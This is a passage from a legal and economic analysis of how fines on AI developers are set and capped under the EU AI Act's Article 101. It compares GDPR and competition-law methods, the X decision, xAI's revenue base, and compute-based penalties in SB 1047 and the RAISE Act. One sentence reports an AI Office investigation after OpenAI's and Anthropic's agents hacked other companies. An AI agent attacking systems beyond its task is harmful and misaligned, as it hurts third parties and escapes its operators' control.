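One of the Board's examples of high seriousness is a telephone company that passed on the contact details of 4 million customers for marketing, against the advice of its own data protection officer. If such a company had €5 billion in turnover, its fine would be capped at €200 million, and the starting amount would fall between €40 million and that cap. The Board says repeatedly that its figures do not fix the fine for a violation.

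Below €500 million of turnover, the cap is the same for companies of every size, so the Board lets authorities reduce the starting amount for smaller ones. Its example is a dating app with €500,000 in turnover that sold sensitive data about its users. The ordinary starting amount would be €4 million to €20 million, at least eight times the app's annual turnover. The authority reduces it to 0.25% of that amount, or €10,000 to €50,000.

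In both competition and data protection law, turnover determines the starting amount of a fine and its cap. Competition law starts from sales in the affected market and caps the fine based on the company's total sales. Data protection law uses total turnover for both, so an authority doesn't have to decide which sales a violation affected. That would often be hard, since a company can leak its customers' data without selling anything extra. But this ties the fine less closely to the violation. Duration multiplies a cartel fine, while under the GDPR it is only one of several factors that make a violation more serious.

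### Whose turnover counts

A large company is usually a group of legally separate companies, and the one that broke the law may have only a small part of the group's turnover. EU competition law deals with this through the concept of an undertaking, an economic unit that can contain several legal entities. A parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves on the market.

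If a parent company owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares, even through a chain of other companies, the authorities may presume that it exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary. The parent can rebut the presumption with evidence that the subsidiary acts on its own. If the parent has a smaller stake, the authorities have to prove that it could exercise decisive influence and did so.

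The GDPR expressly adopts this concept in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. For fines, the recital gives "undertaking" the same meaning as in competition law. Companies disputed the consequences, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on them twice.

The first case involved Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Seule une violation fautive du règlement général sur la protection des données* (2023), the court held that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation, and that if the company belongs to a group, the authority must calculate the fine on the group's turnover.

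That left some doubt about whether group turnover set only the maximum fine or also affected the actual fine. The question came up in a Danish case against ILVA, a furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group, over the data of 350,000 customers. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000) based on the group's turnover. The lower court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner.

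In February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that the whole undertaking's turnover sets the maximum fine. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* reports that the Court also made the group relevant to the actual fine, because authorities must consider the recipient's real economic capacity so that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Authorities don't have to increase every fine in line with the group's size, so a minor failure at a small subsidiary can still bring a small fine, even if the parent is very large.

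Following competition case law, the Board takes turnover from the consolidated accounts for the financial year before the authority's decision, not the year of the violation. A company that grows quickly during an investigation therefore faces a higher cap.

### Article 101 of the AI Act

The AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models are in a single article. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the Commission may fine a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) up to 3% of its annual total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of these ways:

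- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- failing to hand over documents or information the Commission asked for, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested
- refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate

The first item includes the safety duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The measures in the third item can be as severe as withdrawing a model from the market.

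The requirement of intent or negligence protects a developer that broke a rule despite taking proper care, but it would rarely help one that skipped a required safety programme to save money.

Article 101 sets the same cap for all four kinds of violation. In competition law, a company that misleads investigators risks a fine of only 1% of turnover, against 10% for the violation itself, so concealment can be cheaper. A single cap removes that incentive. But it also means that an incomplete answer to a letter carries the same maximum fine as releasing a dangerous model, and only the Commission's choice of amount can distinguish the two.

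When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice or during an investigation. Before imposing the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

As with the GDPR, the fixed sum and the percentage are equal at €500 million of turnover. Below that level the cap is €15 million, so a developer with €10 million in turnover could in theory owe one and a half times its annual sales. For most other violations of the Act, Article 99 caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. Article 101 has no such rule, so small model developers depend on the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

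### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026, but providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, has said it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use formal powers if those fail.

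The AI Office soon used its formal power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies, with questions about safety, security and copyright. Any company that gave misleading answers already risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

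A more pointed inquiry followed in October, when *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Such an investigation can precede formal proceedings to impose a fine, but no fine under Article 101 had been reported by early December 2026.

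The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, at least settles the procedure. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and experts can see the file. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft that has the same ten-year limit and covers platform operators as well as model developers.

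Long time limits allow the Commission to act slowly, and delay can raise the maximum fine for a growing company. Suppose a developer breaks the Act when its turnover is €5 billion, and the Commission decides the case when it is €40 billion. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in competition law, the cap rises from €150 million to €1.2 billion.

### What the AI Act leaves open

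Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation contains a method for calculating the fine. The Commission could borrow one, but the two obvious choices produce different fines.

| Law | Starting amount | Effect of duration | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Up to 30% of affected sales, plus an entry fee for cartels | Multiplies the amount | 10% of total turnover |
| GDPR | A share of the cap, by seriousness | Adds to seriousness | 2% or €10 million; 4% or €20 million |
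| AI Act, Article 101 | No published rule | One factor to consider | 3% or €15 million |

A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, €3 billion of it from selling the model in question in Europe, would face a cap of €600 million. Under the data protection method, the fine for a violation of medium seriousness would start at €60 million to €120 million, however long the violation lasted. Under the competition method, a gravity percentage of 5%, which is in the range for violations other than cartels, would lead to a fine of €150 million for one year or €450 million for three. At the 15% typical of cartels, the fine would start at €450 million and reach the cap before the end of the second year.

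The data protection method looks easier to transfer to AI, since regulators wouldn't have to decide which sales a skipped test affected. Under the competition method, a developer would pay more for each year it delayed fixing a failure, until the fine reached the cap.

A second open question is whether a parent company's turnover counts. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover without mentioning undertakings or parents, and the procedural regulation does not define turnover either. This hardly matters for an independent developer, but it could greatly change the cap for one inside a technology group. If the provider is a subsidiary with €2 billion in turnover and its parent's group has €300 billion, the cap is €60 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €9 billion if the group's does.

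The text gives the narrow reading real support. Article 99 of the same Act uses the word "undertaking" when it sets fines for other violations, so a court could infer that legislators deliberately left it out of Article 101. The Act also lacks a recital like the GDPR's that adopts the competition-law meaning of the word. But Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same words that led the Court to consider the whole group's economic capacity in ILVA. A €60 million cap for one of the world's largest companies would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that fines be dissuasive.

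The Commission will probably argue for group turnover, but it has less support in the legal text than data protection authorities had. If it loses, the parent's wealth might still justify a fine close to the subsidiary's cap, though not above it. An outside investor with a large minority stake is harder to target under any interpretation, because the Commission would have to prove decisive influence.

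Article 101 of the Act also doesn't specify whether a developer that skips a required evaluation and misleads the Commission about it faces one 3% cap or two. In competition law, the 10% cap applies to each infringement separately.

### The case for turnover

The Commission's experience with competition fines is a good argument for using turnover, because it first tried something closer to fixed sums. Its 1998 guidelines started from a lump sum that depended on the gravity of the violation and grew by 10% for each year the violation lasted. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* describes constant criticism that this method discriminated against smaller companies. The Commission tried sorting companies by size, but in practice it used at most four categories, even when one cartel member was many times larger than another. Gibson Dunn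 (2006) called the result "patently unfair".

The Commission complained that the lump sums were too low for large companies, especially in long cartels covering a lot of sales. A percentage addresses this by taking the same share of revenue from a large company as from a small one, which is roughly what supporters mean by an equal sting. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the AI Act's 3% comes to $1.5 billion. The American state laws have the same problem the Commission had with its lump sums in 1998.

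Turnover is also fairly easy to establish. Companies already prepare annual accounts, and the Commission uses official or audited figures where it can. Nobody has to estimate the probability of an accident or find out what a developer would have spent on a safety programme. Companies do contest the calculation in court, but as of 2011 more than 90% of the value of the Commission's competition fines had survived appeal. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) puts the total for these fines at over €42 billion between May 2004 and August 2024.

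Supporters add that turnover shows what a company can afford. The European Data Protection Board treats it as an indication of "size and economic power", and uses it both to raise fines for large groups and to spare the dating app a €4 million fine. Under competition law, the Commission can also, in exceptional cases, reduce a fine that would seriously threaten a company's survival.

The argument that turnover reflects harm is harder to apply to AI. The Commission considers affected sales a good indicator of the damage a violation does over time. This is plausible for a cartel, because every sale at an inflated price harms a buyer. But the harm from skipping a safety test doesn't depend on sales in this way, since a model with few paying customers could cause a catastrophe and a very popular one could go untested for a year without hurting anyone. The case for basing AI fines on turnover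 therefore has to be that it measures a company's size and is easy for authorities to check.

The most important of those merits for this industry may be that a percentage keeps pace with a developer's revenue without new legislation. The EU continues to extend the approach to new fields. In November 2026 the Commission proposed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). That is twice the maximum rate it can apply to a frontier developer under the AI Act.

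## Revenue: how firms can lower the fine and whom it misses

A company that expects a fine based on its turnover has reasons to change its prices, its subsidiaries and the timing of its sales. Companies that commit the same violation can also face very different fines, depending on what else they sell. Bageri and colleagues studied three of these side effects in cartel cases, two of which matter for AI.

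### Side effects of fining cartels on their sales

The EU's cap of 10% of total turnover most protects a company that sells little outside the cartelised market. Suppose the Commission calculates a fine of €800 million for each of two cartel members. A specialist with €1.2 billion in total turnover would pay €120 million, and a conglomerate with €20 billion would pay the full €800 million. Bageri and colleagues see no good reason for the difference. A company at risk of a fine could stay out of new markets to keep its cap low, though they doubt this is common. In a VoxEU article, they add that such a company might split up its business instead.

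Bageri and colleagues would prefer no cap on fines, or one tied to illicit profit or consumers' losses, as in the United States. The usual argument for a cap is that a fine large enough to bankrupt a company would remove a competitor from the market. Bageri and colleagues reply that the threat of bankruptcy also discourages cartels in other industries, and that new owners could take over the bankrupt company and run it with fewer ties to its old partners. A company that expects leniency when its finances are weak also has a reason to borrow more.

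A fine on affected sales can also push up prices if it is too small to deter the cartel. Let Q be the quantity the cartel sells, R(Q) its revenue, and c its marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. Let β be the probability of a fine and φ the share of revenue that the fine takes. The cartel's expected profit is:

R(Q) − cQ − βφR(Q) = (1 − βφ)R(Q) − cQ

The cartel sells more until an extra unit adds nothing to this profit. If R′(Q) is marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit, that happens when (1 − βφ)R′(Q) = c, or:

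R′(Q) = c/(1 − βφ)

With no fine, the cartel would increase output until marginal revenue equals the unit cost c. A fine on revenue works like an increase in production costs, so the cartel sells less at a higher price. A fine on illicit profit would not change quantity or price, because expected profit would be (1 − βφ)(R(Q) − cQ), which is highest at the same quantity whatever the fine.

Bageri and colleagues simulate a market in which the price is 100 minus the quantity sold and each unit costs 30 to make. Without a fine, the cartel sells 35 units at a price of 65. If β is 0.4 and φ is 0.3, it sells about 33 units at a price of about 67, giving up roughly 4 in profit before fines to save nearly 8 in expected fines. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, falls by 11.35%. If the authorities stop the cartel 70% of the way through its natural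 life, the loss is 7.78%, and it ranges from 1.83% when β is 0.1 to 14.72% when β is 0.7.

Those settings are fairly aggressive. With a fine of 15% of sales, close to the Commission's usual gravity percentage, and a detection probability of 0.2, the price in the same market would rise from 65 to about 65.5 and consumers would lose 2.6%. The effect also depends on managers considering a future fine when they set prices.

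For AI, the effect on prices is very small. Even if a developer expected a 20% chance of the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of revenue, it would behave as if serving each customer cost 0.6% more.

Differences in profit margins are a bigger problem. Two cartel members can earn the same illicit profit on very different sales, and the one with the larger sales pays the larger fine. Bageri and colleagues looked up total revenue and profit for companies the Commission had penalised. Revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 times at Exxon Mobil, 91.7 times at the Czech company Unipetrol and 117.4 times at Panasonic. On €10 million of profit, a fine of 15% of sales would be €8.7 million at Nippon Electric Glass's ratio and €176 million at Panasonic's.

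The comparison is rough because it uses each company's overall profit rather than its profit from the cartel. A company that barely broke even in the chosen year will have an enormous ratio even if its cartel was very profitable. The basic point still holds, though. Bageri and colleagues note that industries with high research costs will tend to pay more relative to their profits.

Frontier developers have very high research costs, and some lose money, so comparing a fine with their profits isn't useful. A fine can be compared with what they gain from a violation, but fines based on revenue match that gain even less closely than they do in cartel cases. If two developers, one with $1 billion in revenue and the other with $50 billion, skip the same $50 million safety programme, a fine of 1% of revenue costs the first $10 million and the second $500 million. The larger developer may gain more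 from early release, which would justify part of the difference.

The cap also favours specialists in AI cases, as it does in cartel cases. A technology group that trains a frontier model itself may face a cap based on all its turnover, whereas an independent laboratory with the same model faces one based only on its own. There is a better case for counting a group's other sales in AI than in cartels. A cartel's gain comes from one market, so a conglomerate's other sales are irrelevant, but a group that releases an unsafe model early may also gain customers for its cloud services, phones or search engine.

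### Moving the business out of the fined company

The most effective known way to escape a fine on a company is to dissolve it. In July 2014 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, fined 21 sausage manufacturers and 33 individuals a total of about €338 million for fixing prices. According to McDermott's *Game Over for the „Sausage Gap“*, several manufacturers dissolved the fined companies over the following months and transferred the assets elsewhere in the same group. German law at the time did not let the authority collect the fines from the companies that now held the assets.

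The Bundeskartellamt's *Sausage gap* (2017) reports that two companies in the Zur Mühlen group escaped fines of €128 million. Bell Deutschland, Marten and Sickendiek then escaped about €110 million, nearly all of it Bell's. Altogether the authority lost about €238 million, or 70% of the original total. By June 2017, only about €71 million in fines had become final, against eleven companies and fifteen individuals.

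Germany closed the gap in 2017 by making controlling parent companies liable, as EU competition law already did. The change applied only to new cases, so the sausage makers still did not have to pay their fines.

The German gap existed because the fine attached to one legal entity. If a court reads Article 101 of the AI Act just as narrowly, a developer could move its models, staff and computers to a sister company and leave the fined provider with few assets. After the transfer, the Commission would have to argue that the sister company had continued the same business, and the law doesn't settle that point.

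A developer can also separate training from selling before anything goes wrong, by licensing its model to a second company that sells to customers. If customers pay the seller €10 billion a year and the seller passes on €1 billion in licence fees, the developer's cap under the AI Act is €30 million instead of €300 million. Counting group turnover prevents this reduction if both companies belong to the same group, but not if the seller is an independent cloud company with a minority stake in the developer. Such a partnership can have good commercial reasons unrelated to fines.

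### How the Commission treated Elon Musk's companies

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that caps fines at 6% of a provider's worldwide turnover. The Commission had to decide how far up the chain of ownership to go. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) divides the fine into €45 million for misleading "verified" checkmarks, €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers.

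The Commission at first took a very broad view of who provided X. In July 2024 it named Elon Musk personally and every company he controlled, including the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling company Boring, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the AI developer xAI, and called them the "Musk Group". X objected that these companies worked in unrelated markets and that the Act's drafters had deliberately written "provider" instead of "undertaking".

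The final decision makes four parties liable for the whole fine: X's Irish company, its parent X Holdings, the new parent X.AI Holdings, and Musk. It no longer includes SpaceX, Boring or Neuralink. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, interprets this as the Commission using competition-law tools to reach whoever has decisive influence over the platform.

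The decision is less clear about whose turnover sets the cap. The Commission uses the turnover of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". That unit might consist of just the four parties it fined. But the Commission also cites a rule from EU merger law that adds in the companies controlling a business and any other companies they control, which might bring SpaceX's turnover back into the total. The Commission didn't have to choose between these readings, because each fine was below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, the only figure X supplied despite a request for the rest.

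Officials in Brussels told Eunews (2025) that they had set the amount according to the nature of the infringements. They did not calculate it as a percentage. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the revenues of Musk's other businesses played no part in the amount. His wider holdings had, however, mattered a great deal in the argument over liability.

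The EU's General Court will now examine the approach. In EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings seeks annulment, arguing that the idea of a single economic unit cannot be applied under the Digital Services Act without a mandate from legislators. It also objects to paying for a period before its incorporation. The violations began in August 2023, and X.AI Holdings became X's ultimate parent company in March 2025.

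In September 2026 the American government applied to intervene on the companies' side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission looked behind the corporate structure to reach shareholders and drew in American companies with no connection to X.

A loss for the Commission would weaken its position under the AI Act even more than under the Digital Services Act. Against X, it could point out that the Digital Services Act does not define "provider" and takes its definition of turnover from merger law, which uses the word "undertaking". The AI Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person or other body that develops a model or has one developed, and Article 101 does not borrow a definition of turnover.

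### What a fine on xAI would be measured against

After the X decision, SpaceX acquired xAI in early February 2026, putting X, xAI and SpaceX in one corporate group, as Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), when SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public that May, it named the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York among the risks facing xAI.

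The filing also allows a rough estimate of the cap. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts SpaceX's consolidated revenue at $18.67 billion for 2025 and the revenue of its AI unit, which includes X, at $818 million for the first quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a year at that pace. The AI Act's 3% cap would be about $98 million if only the AI unit's revenue counted, and about $560 million if all of SpaceX's did.

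Before the sale, the Commission would have needed to show that Musk's control of both companies was enough to make SpaceX and xAI one economic unit, a position it dropped in the X case. SpaceX now wholly owns xAI, so if Article 101 covers parent companies at all, the Commission could presume that SpaceX directs xAI. The merger may therefore have raised the maximum fine almost sixfold. For anything xAI did before February 2026, SpaceX could argue, as X.AI Holdings did, that it is not liable for a period when it was not the parent.

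The Commission's list of companies in the Musk Group never included Tesla, whose 2025 sales were about five times SpaceX's revenue. A person can have great influence over a company without the Commission counting its turnover in the base.

### Choosing the year and the revenue

The cap on X's fines depended on turnover in 2024, the financial year before the decision, although the violations had started in 2023. If the Commission reads Article 101 the same way, a growing developer's cap will rise every January. For a developer with turnover of €5 billion in 2027 and €15 billion in 2028, the cap would triple between December 2028 and January 2029.

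A fast-growing developer therefore has a reason to cooperate and get its fine early, while one with falling sales gains from delay.

Developers have some control over the year's revenue as well. They can launch a paid product in January instead of November, or offer discounts in exchange for longer contracts. The merger rule that the Commission applied to X deducts rebates and taxes from sales, so a discount lowers turnover. But few companies would give up much revenue to reduce a fine of at most 3% of turnover, since delaying €1 billion of sales would lower the cap by only €30 million.

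Disputing which revenue counts is much cheaper for a company. In 2011 a British tribunal substantially cut the fines on a cartel of construction recruitment firms because the competition authority had used the wrong measure of affected sales, as Bageri and colleagues report. Similar disputes would arise over AI products. For example, an office software subscription that includes an AI assistant might cost €30 a month and have 100 million subscribers. Affected sales would be €3.6 billion a year if the assistant accounted for €3 of the monthly price, but €12 billion if it accounted for €10, which would more than triple a fine based on those sales.

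Using total turnover as the base avoids this dispute, since the whole €30 counts either way. A smaller question remains about how to count sales through partners. When a cloud company sells access to a model and keeps a fifth of the price, the developer may record either the full price or only its four-fifths share as revenue. On €5 billion of such sales, the choice would change the AI Act's cap on fines by €30 million.

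### Developers with little revenue

All these methods reduce a base that was large to begin with. Some developers have almost no revenue and don't need them.

A laboratory can raise billions from investors and spend it on training before it has a product to sell. This money doesn't count as turnover, so it doesn't raise the fine. Even an established business can spend far out of proportion to its sales. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the SpaceX filing, puts capital spending on AI at $12.7 billion in 2025. A cap based on the AI unit's turnover alone would be $98 million, less than 1% of that spending.

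Other developers use a model only inside the company, perhaps to write software, trade shares or do further AI research. Such a model has no affected sales, and its benefits may show up in revenue years later or never. The AI Act may not cover it, because the Act's duties apply mainly to providers that put a model on the market.

Free releases have the same problem. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Other companies may then earn a great deal by hosting the model, but that revenue doesn't go to the developer. A base of total turnover still reaches a developer that belongs to a large technology group, but neither version of the base reaches a start-up or a charity.

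The table applies the AI Act's cap to some invented developers, on the assumption that a group's whole turnover counts.

| Developer | Affected sales | Total turnover | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that sells a popular model | €20 billion | €20 billion | €600 million |
| Technology group that gives its model away | None | €300 billion | €9 billion |
| Trading firm that uses its model internally, if the Act covers it | None | €1 billion | €30 million |
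| Laboratory that has spent €2 billion on training | €10 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| Small start-up that gives its model away | None | €5 million | €15 million |

The EU's legislators did anticipate low turnover, so the cap never falls below €15 million. That sum is frightening for the small start-up but is less than 1% of what the laboratory has spent on training. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used for the X fine, €15 million is about $17.5 million. A laboratory that skipped the $50 million safety programme would therefore save a net $32.5 million even if the Commission were certain to catch it and imposed the maximum. With a detection probability of 0.2, the expected fine is $3.5 million.

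A laboratory that commits several violations might face a larger total fine. In the X decision, the Commission applied the 6% ceiling to each infringement separately. If it applied the €15 million ceiling the same way, a laboratory would have to commit fifteen violations before its fines could reach the $250 million needed to deter it.

Legislators could raise the minimum cap to about €215 million, which would be enough in this example. But the same cap would apply to a start-up with ten employees and €10 million in turnover. Turnover doesn't distinguish this start-up from the laboratory that spent €2 billion on training, because it is €10 million for both.

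A power to ban a model may deter better than a fine here. A laboratory that plans to sell its model next year has a lot to lose if the Commission orders the model off the market. The threat is much weaker against a free release, since the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In their VoxEU article, Bageri and colleagues recommend criminal sanctions, including debarment, for the similar case of cartel members that have too little money to pay an adequate fine or that hide their money.

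### Whether fines based on turnover deter

Economists disagree about whether cartel fines are high enough to deter. Bageri and colleagues suspect that they often aren't, because competition authorities keep finding new cartels, but acknowledge in VoxEU that others dispute this. Connor and Lande (2012) subtitled their paper on cartels "Crime Pays", while Allain and colleagues (2011) called underdeterrence a myth.

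The number of cartels that authorities discover can't resolve the dispute, because it leaves out both the cartels that fines prevented and those that remain hidden. The hidden ones matter because the more there are, the lower a member's chance of being fined. If a cartel adds 10% of sales to its members' profits each year, the gain assumed in the American guidelines, a member gains 30% of a year's sales over three years. A European fine of 15% for gravity for each of the three years, plus a 15% entry fee, would be 60% of a year's sales. Leaving aside customers' lawsuits and discounts for confessing, that fine deters a member only if the chance of paying it is at least one half.

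The X case shows how one company responded to the threat of a fine. From July 2024 X knew that the Commission considered three of its practices illegal, and that each could cost it up to 6% of turnover. X displayed a banner about its verification policy for about four months in 2025, but when the Commission issued its decision that December, it found all three violations still going on. One company with an unusual owner is weak evidence of how firms in general respond, especially as X insisted that it was complying. Companies that change their practices after a warning never appear in a fining decision. The Commission also threatened X with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it failed to comply with the decision, which may put more pressure on a company that is still breaking the rules.

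X may simply have expected a fine far below the maximum, which is what it received. Euronews (2025) described the €120 million as well below the ceiling and small beside the fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta that April under the EU's rules for large technology companies. The Commission blacked out X Holdings' turnover in the decision, so the exact gap isn't public, but SpaceX's later accounts, which include X and xAI, allow a rough comparison. Six per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue is about $1.1 billion, and the largest of X's three fines, at about $52 million, is roughly a twentieth of that. Fabbri suspects that large platforms worry less about fines of this size than about having to reveal how their services work.

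A developer deciding whether to pay for a safety programme will consider the expected fine much more than the cap. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a fine set at a twentieth of the AI Act's cap would be $75 million. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected fine is $15 million, so skipping a $50 million programme is cheaper.

The Commission might be stricter with a dangerous AI model than with misleading checkmarks. But it lowered X's fine because the Digital Services Act was new and this was the first decision under it. The first developer to face a fine under Article 101 could ask for the same reduction.

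## Compute cost: how the fine is calculated and how it can be lowered

A fine based on compute cost, the price of the computing power used to train a model, would be larger for a laboratory that spent €2 billion on training than for a ten-person start-up, even if both had €10 million in turnover. No AI law in force uses this base. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that used it, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A similar clause in a New York bill was removed in the first round of amendments in 2025.

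### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The version that reached the governor required developers of these models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

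A developer that broke these rules could owe a fine of up to 10% of the model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. The fine applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which might have been far larger than the fine.

The harm did not have to be critical for a fine to apply under SB 1047. The penalty clause doesn't use that term, so a single injury could have been enough. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's clause-by-clause reading of the bill, does describe the fine in places as following a critical harm.

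A developer that never published its protocol would have owed no fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed, although a court could have ordered it to publish. By contrast, SB 53, which California adopted a year later, applies its $1 million penalty to a missing document even if nobody is hurt.

SB 1047 used fixed sums for auditors and operators of large computing clusters, who had no training run of their own to measure. Their penalties started at $50,000 and could reach $10 million for a set of related violations.

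### How the penalty clause changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The April version, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), already had the 10% and 30% rates but applied them to the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor cost". Under that version, a court could impose the fine without any harm, but it needed harm or an imminent risk to issue an injunction or order the developer to delete the model.

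Development cost is a broad measure, and much of it depends on bookkeeping. A developer might buy data for three models, abandon one of them, and use its training chips to serve customers as well. It could then argue that very little of this spending belonged to the model that led to the fine.

In June, legislators replaced development cost with the cost of the computing power, as the redline on Legiplex shows. The computing power was to be priced at average cloud rates at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post, approved of most of that month's changes but objected to the new $100 million coverage threshold. It welcomed the change to computing cost as a defence against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of loading costs onto a successful film until it shows no profit. An AI developer would instead have wanted to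 move costs off the model to lower the fine.

Amendments in August added the harm requirement for the fine. Zvi reports that Anthropic was behind many of them. The final text also no longer named deletion as a remedy, though it let a court grant injunctions and any other relief it thought appropriate.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. His objection was to the coverage threshold, and it doesn't settle whether compute cost would be a good basis for a fine.

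### New York's first version

Assemblymember Alex Bores drew on SB 1047 when he wrote New York's RAISE Act. The bill he introduced on 5 March 2025 used compute cost both as a coverage threshold and as a base for penalties. Under that bill (New York State Senate, *A. 6453*), a developer that broke the safety rules would owe up to 5% of the compute cost of all its frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for a later one. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), written that week, gives the same percentages.

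The New York bill's rates were half of those in California's SB 1047, but they applied to the total compute cost of training all the developer's frontier models, while SB 1047 counted only one model. The New York bill also allowed fines when no harm had occurred.

The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $250 million for a developer that had spent $5 billion on training frontier models. That happens to be the penalty needed to deter a developer from skipping a $50 million safety programme when the chance of being caught is 0.2.

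The bill required developers to report their updated total compute cost to the Attorney General each year, and it set the fine as a percentage of the total "as reported". A developer that underreported this cost would therefore have reduced its fine. Knowingly filing a false report was also a violation, but that penalty was a percentage of the same false total.

The first amended text replaced the percentages with fixed maximum fines. The Assembly's version dates from 16 May (Plural Policy, 2025), and the New York State Senate's matching print sets the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. That print also removes the duty to report compute cost but keeps the annual audit that the report was supposed to accompany.

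| Text | Base | Maximum, first and later violations | What triggers the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Cost of developing the model, without labour | 10%, 30% | Any violation |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Compute cost of the model | 10%, 30% | Any violation from 2026 |
| SB 1047, as passed | Compute cost of the model | 10%, 30% | A violation from 2026 that causes harm or an imminent threat |
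| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | 5%, 15% | Any violation of the safety and transparency rules |
| RAISE Act, May 2025 | Fixed sum | $10 million, $30 million | Any violation of the safety and transparency rules |

Industry objections are the most likely reason for the change. An undated letter from nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, objects to the original clause because fines tied to total compute spending penalise "the very resources that drive AI research and development" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). Bores was listening to the industry. He had sent two drafts to the major developers before introducing the bill, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025). But none of this proves that the letter caused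 the amendment.

The new sums, $10 million and $30 million, are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the same as the penalties under SB 1047 for the cheapest model it covered. New York may have taken California's minimum and applied it to every developer. The change raised the maximum for developers with less than $200 million in total compute cost and lowered it for developers above that. For the developer with $5 billion in compute cost, the maximum for a first violation fell from $250 million to $10 million, and a later amendment reduced it to $1 million.

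### Working out the fine

To calculate compute cost, start with the number of operations in the training run. Divide it by the number a chip really completes each second, convert the result to hours, and multiply by the hourly price of renting the chip. If N is the number of operations, f the chip's top speed in operations per second, u the share of that speed it achieves in practice, w the hourly price and r the maximum rate, the most a developer can owe is:

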